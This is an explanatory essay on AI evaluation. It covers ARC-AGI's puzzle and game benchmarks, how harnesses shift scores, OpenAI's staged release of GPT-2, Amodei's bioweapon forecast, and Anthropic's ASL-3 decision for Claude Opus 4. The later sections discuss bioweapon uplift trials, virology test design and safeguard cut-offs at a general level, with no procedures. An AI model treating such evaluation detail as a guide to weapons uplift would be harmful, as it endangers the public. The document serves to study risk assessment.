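Chollet's 2019 proposal defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than the ability to imitate a person. The definition takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how different the new task was from earlier ones. By this measure, someone who plays decent chess after ten games has shown more intelligence than someone who needed ten thousand. Deep Blue showed almost none, however well it played, because its engineers had supplied the skill.

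To measure this, Chollet made a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the solver must find it from a few examples. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has about things like objects, counting and simple geometry.

Here is a simplified version of one such puzzle. In the first example, a black grid contains a ring of eight green squares around a single black square, which turns yellow in the solved version. One rule that fits is that the middle of every green shape turns yellow. The second example has two larger green outlines, one of which has a gap. In the solved version, yellow fills the whole interior of the closed outline, but the outline with the gap is unchanged. The first rule doesn't fit this result, but both examples fit the rule that yellow fills any area completely enclosed by green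 squares.

Now the solver gets a new grid, in which a small closed outline sits inside a bigger one that has a gap. In the correct answer, the inside of the small outline turns yellow, while the space between the two outlines stays black, because paint there would leak out through the gap. The solver has to get every square right. A programmer could easily write a program for this rule, but it would be useless on the next puzzle, which might be about counting shapes or continuing a pattern.

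Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, later set up a nonprofit, the ARC Prize Foundation, to run the tests and award prizes. ARC Prize describes the benchmark as a measure of general intelligence through "skill acquisition efficiency". This claim is much stronger than the one Jones and Bergen make for the Turing test, and it is better founded, because the puzzles were designed to resist the kind of preparation that let computers win at chess.

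### Three versions in seven years

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years, and GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, scored 76% within the foundation's cost limit and 88% with about 170 times as much computing. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $2,000 a task. A person might solve one in a few minutes, so although o3's score was close to human level, its efficiency, the subject of Chollet's definition, was far below it.

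The foundation announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that need longer chains of reasoning. eWeek reported launch scores including 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and zero for Claude 3.7. The foundation had tested more than 400 people in San Diego to check that humans could solve the puzzles. According to AI Engineer, this showed that people could solve every puzzle in the set, but not that every participant could, which makes "easy for people" a looser standard than it sounds.

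Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly again. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches v3 interactive benchmark and 10k agent contest* (2025) reported that xAI had reached 16% by July. The foundation also held a contest with strict limits on computing, which was won with a score of 24% at 20 cents a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By March 2026, TBPN Digest described the test as saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high for it to distinguish between them.

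Cheap systems remained well short of that. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a puzzle solver that doesn't use a neural network, the technology behind language models. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by built-in knowledge of the kinds of pattern the puzzles use. It solved 13% of the public puzzles at $0.000035 each, and scored 32% on the contest leaderboard when combined with the previous year's winner. Case and Danger see this as a sign of some fluid intelligence, and it may be, but on Chollet's definition much of the credit should go to them, because they knew what sort of puzzle was coming.

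Knoop claims more narrowly that the series predicts what AI systems are about to become useful for. In his account, AI systems beat the first version when reasoning models appeared, and the second when models became good at working through programming jobs on their own. This forecast is more sensible than one about general intelligence because people can check it within a year or two. But so far it rests on two cases, and Knoop matched each test to its breakthrough after the fact.

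The third version came out on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of small, handmade turn-based games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. Players have to experiment to discover what counts as winning, and then win. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so finishing a game with many wasted actions scores lower than learning it quickly. People could solve all of the games, while AI systems scored below 1% at launch.

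That contrast was slightly overstated. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from published logs of human play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. People as a group could solve every game, but a typical person took more actions than the baseline or gave up on some games. Even so, 48% was far above what any AI system could score at the time.

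### How the harness changes the score

In September 2026, on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. The model and the games were the same, and the scores differed because of the *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software around a model. The harness determines which tools the model can use, what it retains between requests, and what happens when the conversation gets too long.

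A harness matters so much because a language model by itself keeps nothing between requests. Before each move in a game, the harness has to send the model whatever it will need to know about the earlier moves. The model is like someone who is learning an unfamiliar board game, loses their memory after every turn, and has only the notes they thought to write.

OpenAI had noticed this problem in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. When the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the older material instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced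 a sixth as much text.

The foundation then began reporting results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the model developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

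| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are 37 points apart, but they come from different rows. With effort fixed at "high", the gap is 45 points. Scores in the Standard column depend heavily on the effort setting, though more effort doesn't always help, since "none" beats "low". The setting hardly affects scores in the other column. On these games, memory helped Astra far more than extra reasoning did.

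The two scores suit different purposes. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and by that measure Astra improved on Sol's 7.8% to reach 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared the 99.9% with the 7.8%, which mixes up the model's improvement with the harness's. The higher score is more relevant to what Astra can do for a user, because any developer can switch on the same features. Safety testers should also care about the higher score, since someone intent on misuse would choose the harness with the better memory.

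The Provider Adapter only lets the model keep its own earlier reasoning, as human players do without trying. It gives the model no information about the games, so it would be wrong to dismiss the 99.9% score as cheating. The foundation replies that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with notes alone. That's a reasonable demand of a rival to human intelligence, but the human testers didn't have to play that way.

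Other harnesses add more than memory. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model with an official score of 30.16%, completed every level when run with the Strands toolkit. The claim comes from the toolkit's maker and deserves some caution, though The Next Web also reports that an Nvidia harness got the same model through all the levels. If both reports are right, Astra was not the only model able to finish ARC-AGI-3, and the official score of 30% understated a system that could do nearly everything on the test. That is a much larger error than the ones at issue in most benchmark disputes.

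### Whether Astra is AGI

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It kept to that position in September, calling Astra's results a step change but adding, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its reasons were that the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

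According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to have called Astra itself AGI, because Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, challenges him for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, found Astra impressive. But he suspected it would have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and said the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were. He published this on the day of the release, so it was a prediction rather than a finding.

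The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which gives some support to Brockman's side. Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median among players who finished the level, so it leaves out players who got stuck. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines even after machines could finish the games, and it openly says it was wrong.

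So Astra has a good claim to meeting the second half of the definition, at least for small games on a screen. But the definition requires "any skill", and a few hundred games by one group of designers are a small and narrow sample of what people can learn to do. The efficiency measure is also incomplete by Chollet's standard, because it counts only the actions taken inside a game and leaves out any practice on games and puzzles during the model's training.

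Results on other tests suggest that Astra's general ability did not improve as much as its ARC-AGI-3 score. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, gave Astra the same score on its broad intelligence index as its predecessor. Astra made fewer factual errors and did better on long office tasks, but got worse at banking support and scientific programming. The index may have been too easy to detect the improvement, and Artificial Analysis replaced it with a harder version the next day. Still, if ARC-AGI-3 measured general intelligence directly, an eightfold rise in score should come with improvement on a broad set of other tasks.

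It is also unclear whose definition of AGI to use. OpenAI has traditionally defined it by economically valuable work, and an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the two scores pointed out that the company had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks. OpenAI turned to such tasks in its next launch, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports the model's results in office work, law and programming, but no new ARC-AGI score.

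### When nobody can write the next test

When o3 did well on his first set of puzzles, Chollet had proposed a different way to tell whether general intelligence has arrived. He wrote that people will know it has when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, doing well on any one version of ARC-AGI is not enough to show general intelligence. Each version is an attempt to find a remaining gap between people and AI, and another version follows if a gap still exists.

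This corrects the mistake that people made about chess. An engineer can build a machine for a task announced in advance, but not for one that somebody will invent next year after studying the machine's weaknesses. Deep Blue would have failed at once, because it couldn't have answered even a simple question such as what checkmate is. This approach also somewhat weakens the complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts, because the stated procedure is to keep inventing new tasks.

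Chollet's criterion resembles a Turing test with much better interrogators. The interrogators in the San Diego experiment had five minutes and mostly made small talk. Chollet's are professional puzzle designers who have years to look for a failure, and it doesn't matter whether the machine sounds human.

Test designers can't use the criterion to decide in advance which result would be enough. A single task that people find easy and the system can't do shows that the criterion has not been met. Showing that it has been met would require establishing that no such task exists, and failing to find one is only evidence of that. Designers could estimate the remaining gap by random sampling if they had a list of all the kinds of task there are, but nobody has one. With such a list, they could pick 100 kinds of easy task at random. A system that was bad at 3% of all such kinds would do well on all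 100 only about 5% of the time (0.97 to the power of 100), so if a system did well on all of them, designers could be fairly confident that the gap was below 3%.

The criterion's wording is also ambiguous. ARC-AGI-2 counted a puzzle as humanly solvable even if many participants failed it. "Hard for AI" might mean hard with the Standard harness or hard with the best one available, and in September 2026 scores with the two were 37 points apart. If tying a shoelace counts as a task, the criterion can't be met until robotics improves. A system that could learn almost everything people can, but always had a few odd blind spots, would have general intelligence by the ordinary definition but not by Chollet's.

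Both sides could agree on the terms before the result was known, which they can't do with the open-ended version. For example, twenty designers might get six months with a system to produce fifty puzzles that it can't solve but nine in ten adults can solve within ten minutes. If they failed, the system would pass. This would again be a single milestone, but a far better one than chess, because the developer wouldn't know what to prepare for. Passing would still show only that these twenty designers couldn't produce enough such puzzles in the time they had.

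The foundation says it is looking at how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build better AI systems, and Case and Danger already refer to an ARC-AGI-4 on innovation. Most people can't do AI research, and original ideas don't come easily to anyone. If the next test consists of tasks that people also find hard, a low score won't show that Chollet's gap is still open. Choosing such tasks might even mean that the designers are struggling to think of tasks that are easy for people but that machines can't do, which by his criterion would be evidence that general intelligence is close.

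## Two forecasts of danger: GPT-2 in 2019 and bioweapon help in 2023

Simon and Hofstadter forecast what machines would be able to do. A forecast that an AI system will be dangerous is also about people, because someone has to want to misuse the system and do more harm with it than they could have done without it. Dario Amodei had a part in two well-known forecasts of this kind. In 2019 he co-wrote OpenAI's announcement that it would withhold a language model called GPT-2. In 2023, as chief executive of Anthropic, he warned the US Senate about AI systems and biological weapons.

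### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training. It could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs in fluent English, but even on familiar topics only about half of its samples were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

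AI researchers usually published their trained models, but OpenAI published only a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the full model, training data and training code. It listed four malicious uses that worried it: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages.

OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped mainly to give the field time to discuss the implications. But it didn't say how much misuse it expected, or what test result would show that the full model was safe to publish. It set no capability threshold, so nobody could later check whether GPT-2 had reached one.

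In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study how people used each before publishing the next. The credibility scores in the table come from a survey by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who asked people to rate news stories written by the three larger versions.

| Parameters | Published in 2019 | Credibility out of 10 |
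|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

### What OpenAI found in nine months

The survey followed an earlier study in which Kreps and McCain gave GPT-2 the start of a real New York Times article and picked the most readable continuations. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of participants found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real ones. For the later survey, the researchers screened the output with a script instead of by hand, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Many participants noticed factual mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

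OpenAI said in November that the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to publish the full model. That is reasonable for a single decision, but a developer who always compares a new model with the last one could eventually approve any model, as long as each step was small.

Detection was less reassuring, because OpenAI's detector was right about 95% of the time and OpenAI thought a usable one would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Such high accuracy is needed because when few posts are machine-written, most of the posts that a 95% accurate detector flags are written by people. Detectors of AI-written essays have the same base-rate problem. If 1 post in 100 were machine-written, about 91% of the posts flagged by a detector with 99.9% accuracy would be machine-written.

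OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organized hate movements. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people who understood little about the technology and had apparently heard of it through the news coverage. The talk had died down by mid-May, and OpenAI found no one writing code for a malicious product.

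This is good evidence against a wave of misuse by amateurs, but much weaker evidence about governments and organized criminals, who don't plan their operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates three questions about a possible misuse: whether a system can do it at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that GPT-2 could write propaganda for four extremist ideologies after further training, and the Cornell surveys showed that people believed its news stories. But OpenAI found hardly anyone trying to misuse it in these ways.

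Part of the explanation is probably that writing the text is only one step in a disinformation campaign. Someone still had to check GPT-2's output and get it past the social media platforms. Solaiman and colleagues note that platforms rely heavily on signals other than the text, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address. A more fluent language model doesn't change those signals. So the credibility of GPT-2's news stories was a poor measure of how dangerous the model was.

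### False alarm or experiment?

Many researchers thought from the start that OpenAI was exaggerating. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, reported that academics working on language had reacted mostly negatively. They claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to attract media attention. In a tweet reprinted by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and making its work harder to reproduce. But some people who knew the technology were impressed. A former OpenAI intern who had worked on similar systems was "pretty shocked" by how good the samples were (*OpenAI’s GPT-2*, KDnuggets, 2019).

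The critics turned out to be right about the model itself. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and a group at Brown University published its own version that month. OpenAI published the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never materialized. The delay could have prevented them only during the nine months it lasted, because after that anyone could download the model.

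In OpenAI's defense, it never claimed to know that GPT-2 was dangerous. The Decoder attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, but it doesn't appear in the announcement. Waiting can be sensible when a developer is unsure and a delay would do little harm, even if the danger is unlikely.

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that GPT-2's staged release wasn't particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose of staged release as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. How much time it allows depends on how well the developer keeps control of the model. Stability AI planned a similar release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023)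 records that the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access.

OpenAI's concerns also hold up better if read as being about language models in general. In 2020 it began selling access to GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation and was surprised by how much of the misuse took other forms, such as racist role-play and spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had listed spam as a risk in 2019, so it had predicted a real misuse, but for GPT-2 rather than GPT-3.

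The damage to credibility lasted much longer than the nine months. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* describes this as the first such decision by a major developer since GPT-2. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic put a model of the same class on sale two months later. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summed up both episodes as "Scare, hype, release" and noted that Amodei and two other Anthropic founders had signed the GPT-2 announcement.

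The evidence in the two cases was very different. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of text and a list of worries, while in 2026 Anthropic could point to thousands of serious software flaws that the model had found, some of them decades old. People are entitled to trust a forecaster less after a false alarm, so the company's history is a reason to check those findings, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

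### The Senate testimony

On 25 July 2023 Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee about the regulation of AI. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that some steps in using biology to cause harm require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. AI systems at the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated two to three years ahead and saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to supply all of it, unless developers put suitable safeguards in place. If they could, many more people would have the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

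The following week, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei to make this more concrete. Amodei said that Anthropic had worked with leading experts on biological attacks for about six months and had gone through all the many steps of the process. For some steps the information is easy to look up, and he wasn't worried about a chatbot repeating it. For others it is scattered across many textbooks, or exists only as practical know-how, such as recognizing what went wrong when a procedure fails.

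Anthropic tested whether its models could fill those gaps and found that they sometimes could but mostly couldn't. The models also made things up, which Amodei called "the thing that's keeping us safe". Newer models did better than older ones, and he expected a real problem in two or three years if the trend continued.

A hypothetical example shows why an occasional success might be worth worrying about. Suppose a process has ten missing steps, a model gets each right independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that is right half the time on each step gets all ten right in about 1 attempt in 1,000. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. Steady progress on single steps could therefore produce a sudden change in what the model can do overall. In reality, some mistakes can be corrected and some steps are much harder than others, so the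 change might be more gradual or come at a different time.

Amodei had much better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019, because Anthropic had asked experts to break the harmful process into steps and had tested models on the difficult ones. But outsiders couldn't check this evidence, since he described the findings to the Senate only in very general terms and offered private briefings for the details. This was the responsible choice, but the public had to accept the trend on the word of a company with a stake in how AI is regulated.

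Like the forecasts about chess, this forecast also had an unstated premise. It assumed that lack of knowledge is a large part of what stops people from carrying out biological attacks, and that they could use the knowledge if a chatbot supplied it. If amateurs fail mainly because laboratory work requires hands-on practice, a model could fill every gap on the experts' list and still not help them much.

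Earlier in the same interview, Amodei gave another reason to doubt his forecast. He said that a model's average success at predicting the next word improves very smoothly as developers make it larger, but that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict". He compared this to the weather, where averages are easier to forecast than a particular day. He had given a date for one of these specific abilities, helping with the missing steps of a biological attack.

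### "It could be 50-50"

Patel told Amodei that, in hindsight, it was laughable to think GPT-2 could have done anything bad, so the new warning might be exaggerated too. Amodei replied that the 2019 announcement had been an experiment, meant to establish a habit of caution when nobody knew what was dangerous. He compared it to the Asilomar conference of the 1970s, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA before they knew whether anyone could do serious harm with it.

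He conceded that people judge the organization as well as what it says, and wondered whether the public can take in any message more complicated than "this thing right here is dangerous". The reception of GPT-2 suggests his worry was at least partly justified, since people remember the warning much better than the doubts that came with it.

Amodei said that he and his colleagues had far more evidence by 2023 and were now "well calibrated". A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 50% likely happen about half the time, and it takes many forecasts to establish this. Amodei wouldn't call the danger in two to three years certain, and said, "It could be 50-50."

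A single outcome can hardly prove a forecast at those odds wrong. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A sceptic who had said 5% would score 0.9025 if the event happened and 0.0025 if it didn't. So the outcome can show whether Amodei's forecast was more accurate than the sceptic's, but only if people agree on what event was forecast.

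The 2023 bioweapon forecast has circulated in several versions. Dario Amodei's written testimony is about what AI systems would be able to do without suitable safeguards. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes him as warning of systems "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", and the quoted passage doesn't mention safeguards. Readers could easily misremember this as a prediction that attacks would happen by 2026, which he never made.

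The condition about safeguards makes the forecast even harder to score. Anthropic had added safeguards to its own models even before the hearing. If nobody carries out an attack, the models may be unable to help, or the safeguards may be working. Testers can find out which by studying a version of the model without safeguards, but the public can't.

Amodei's forecast of two to three years pointed to a date between July 2025 and July 2026. Halfway through that period, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". That statement could be true whether or not his forecast had come true.

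### Three ways to score the forecast

At least three events might reasonably count as the forecast coming true. A developer might declare that a model has reached a threshold for help with biological weapons, a controlled trial might show uplift, or someone might carry out an attack with a model's help.

By this criterion Amodei did well, if a precautionary decision counts. Anthropic switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, 22 months after his testimony, because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the threshold for them. Amodei's own company therefore decided whether his forecast had come true, using a threshold it had written itself. A developer does know its own models best and can test them without safeguards. But a cautious company will act before it is sure that the ability exists, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and a company in a hurry to sell its model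 may act too late.

An uplift study comes closest to testing what Amodei described. The forecast has done worse on this kind of test so far. A 2025 trial with novices in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material, found no clear uplift. According to Homeland Security News Wire, SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' chat transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Amodei had relied on that same weakness in 2023 to keep people safe. A trial's result applies only to the models and participants tested, though, and the models may be out of date by the time the researchers publish. For safety, participants also have to work on a harmless substitute for the real process.

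No large-scale biological attack is publicly known to have been carried out with the help of an AI system, but there have been suspicious cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose work with its models could have supported weapons development. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, drawing on The Guardian, puts the number of cases at five and notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. It also describes an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, in which the suspects had used chatbots. It isn't clear whether the chatbots' answers helped them.

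Attacks matter most, but they are the worst of the three for scoring forecasts because they are so rare. Suppose a large attack has a 1% chance of happening in a given year if AI systems provide no real help, and a 5% chance if they do. For someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely, a year without an attack should lower the probability that the systems provide real help only from 50% to 49%. An attack would be stronger evidence, but investigators would still have to work out whether the attackers could have succeeded without the AI system.

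## Claude Opus 4 and the first bioweapon threshold

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It had not established that the model had this ability.

### The burden of proof

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the wording of the threshold, which the company called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", such as people with an undergraduate science degree, in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one of these weapons. (Anthropic's thresholds of 2026, CB-1 and CB-2, separate known weapons from novel ones.)

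No number defines "significantly", and the wording of the threshold varies. The system card, the test report Anthropic published with the model, describes the threshold as helping someone create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. A model that was useful at only one of those stages would meet the first version but perhaps not the second. The baseline is clearer, since Anthropic compared the model's help with what people could achieve using the tools of 2023.

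According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the policy requires the stricter safeguards if a model has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below. So most of Anthropic's tests are designed so that a poor score shows the model is safely below the threshold. Tests that could show a model has reached it are harder to run and usually need human participants.

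Under ASL-3, separate AI models called classifiers check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material related to biological weapons. More than 100 security measures also make it harder for criminals and other non-state groups to steal the model.

The test results were only part of the reason for the decision. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had improved somewhat on weapons-related tests, and after its release Anthropic decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next top model even if the company hadn't yet found them necessary. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to practice running them.

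### Mixed results

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, alongside Claude Opus 4 and concluded that it was below the threshold. Comparing the two models shows which tests led to the different conclusions. The long virology tasks allowed five attempts.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Up to 2.8× is acceptable, 5× or more adds significant risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
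| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

The 33 knowledge questions didn't separate the models. Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts on 18 of them, one more than either newer model, and Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

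The long virology tasks separated the models better. A model working on its own with software tools had to design a workflow and write laboratory protocols. Opus 4 scored above the rule-in line on one task and below it on the other. Anthropic wrote that this increased its concern, but didn't say how it would count a split result.

Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also spent three days questioning the models, a method called expert red-teaming. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, though it still made critical errors that would have stopped many people. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before.

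Applied strictly, the cut-offs give contradictory results. The planning trial and the knowledge questions put Opus 4 below the threshold, the first virology task put it above, and the other two tests were inconclusive. Anthropic had to use judgment to combine the results, and it gave most weight to the tests on which Opus 4 had outperformed earlier models.

### The planning trial

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

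The gain from Opus 4 was 38 percentage points, but Anthropic expressed uplift as a ratio, 63 divided by 25, or about 2.5. (The published 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores.)

The ratio of 2.53 was slightly under the acceptable limit of 2.8. It would have reached the limit if the group with Claude had averaged 70%, 7 points more than it did, and Anthropic gave both groups' averages as plus or minus 13 points. The ratio is even more sensitive to the control group's score. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8 with no change in the Opus 4 group's score. If the 13 points describe the spread among nine individuals in each group, the 95% range for the ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.6, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the limit.

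Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI, that the upper cut-off may have been impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%. If scores stopped at 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4, so even perfect plans could not have shown significant additional risk. Anthropic had an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if Ho and Berg's best guess at the formula is right (the gain divided by the assisted group's score), it is equivalent to the fivefold cut-off. Anthropic didn't say whether the scale went above 100%.

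### Where the cut-offs come from

Anthropic attributes the figures of 2.8 and 5 to its threat analysis, and says that its best estimates of real-world uplift rely on a probabilistic model. Ho and Berg couldn't tell how it had arrived at them. A simple model of this kind would multiply three quantities:

$$\text{expected deaths} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{deaths per success}$$

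Suppose, with invented numbers, that amateurs make 10 attempts a year, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and a success kills a million people. That gives 100 expected deaths a year. An AI system that multiplied the chance of success by 2.8 would add 180, and one that multiplied it by 5 would add 400. A developer might tolerate the first increase but not the second. But with 100 attempts a year, the same ratios would add 1,800 and 4,000. So whether a ratio is acceptable depends on how many people try, which a planning trial can't measure, and on how much extra risk society should accept, which is not an empirical question.

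The calculation also assumes, with little reason, that a plan with 2.5 times the score has 2.5 times the chance of working. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, even those written with Opus 4. If one such failure ruins an attempt, the chance of success was close to zero in both groups, and the ratio of their scores is almost useless for measuring real danger. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures, which would matter to an attacker who had time to find and fix the remaining ones.

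Anthropic acknowledges that a written exercise is a much weaker proxy than a real scenario, and says it used similar cut-offs anyway to be conservative. This is conservative only if the exercise overstates how much the model would help. The exercise might understate that help, because a determined group would have months with the model instead of the exercise's two days.

To validate the cut-offs, researchers could first give the same exercise to trained microbiologists. If the microbiologists averaged 60%, a score of 63% would be far more worrying than if they averaged 95%. Several graders could mark the same plans independently to check that the scores don't depend on the grader. The most useful evidence would come from having people carry out plans for a harmless substitute in a laboratory, to see whether higher-scoring plans succeed more often. Even then, researchers would have to guess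 the number of attempts, because there have been too few real ones to estimate a rate.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is a better-documented proxy. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built it to measure whether an AI system can help when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists usually learn how to fix failed experiments from colleagues and their own failures, so a test of textbook facts wouldn't measure that skill.

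According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the questions came from 68 virologists with almost six years of research experience on average. They contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

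SecureBio tested virologists only on questions in the specialties they had named, and they averaged 22.1%.

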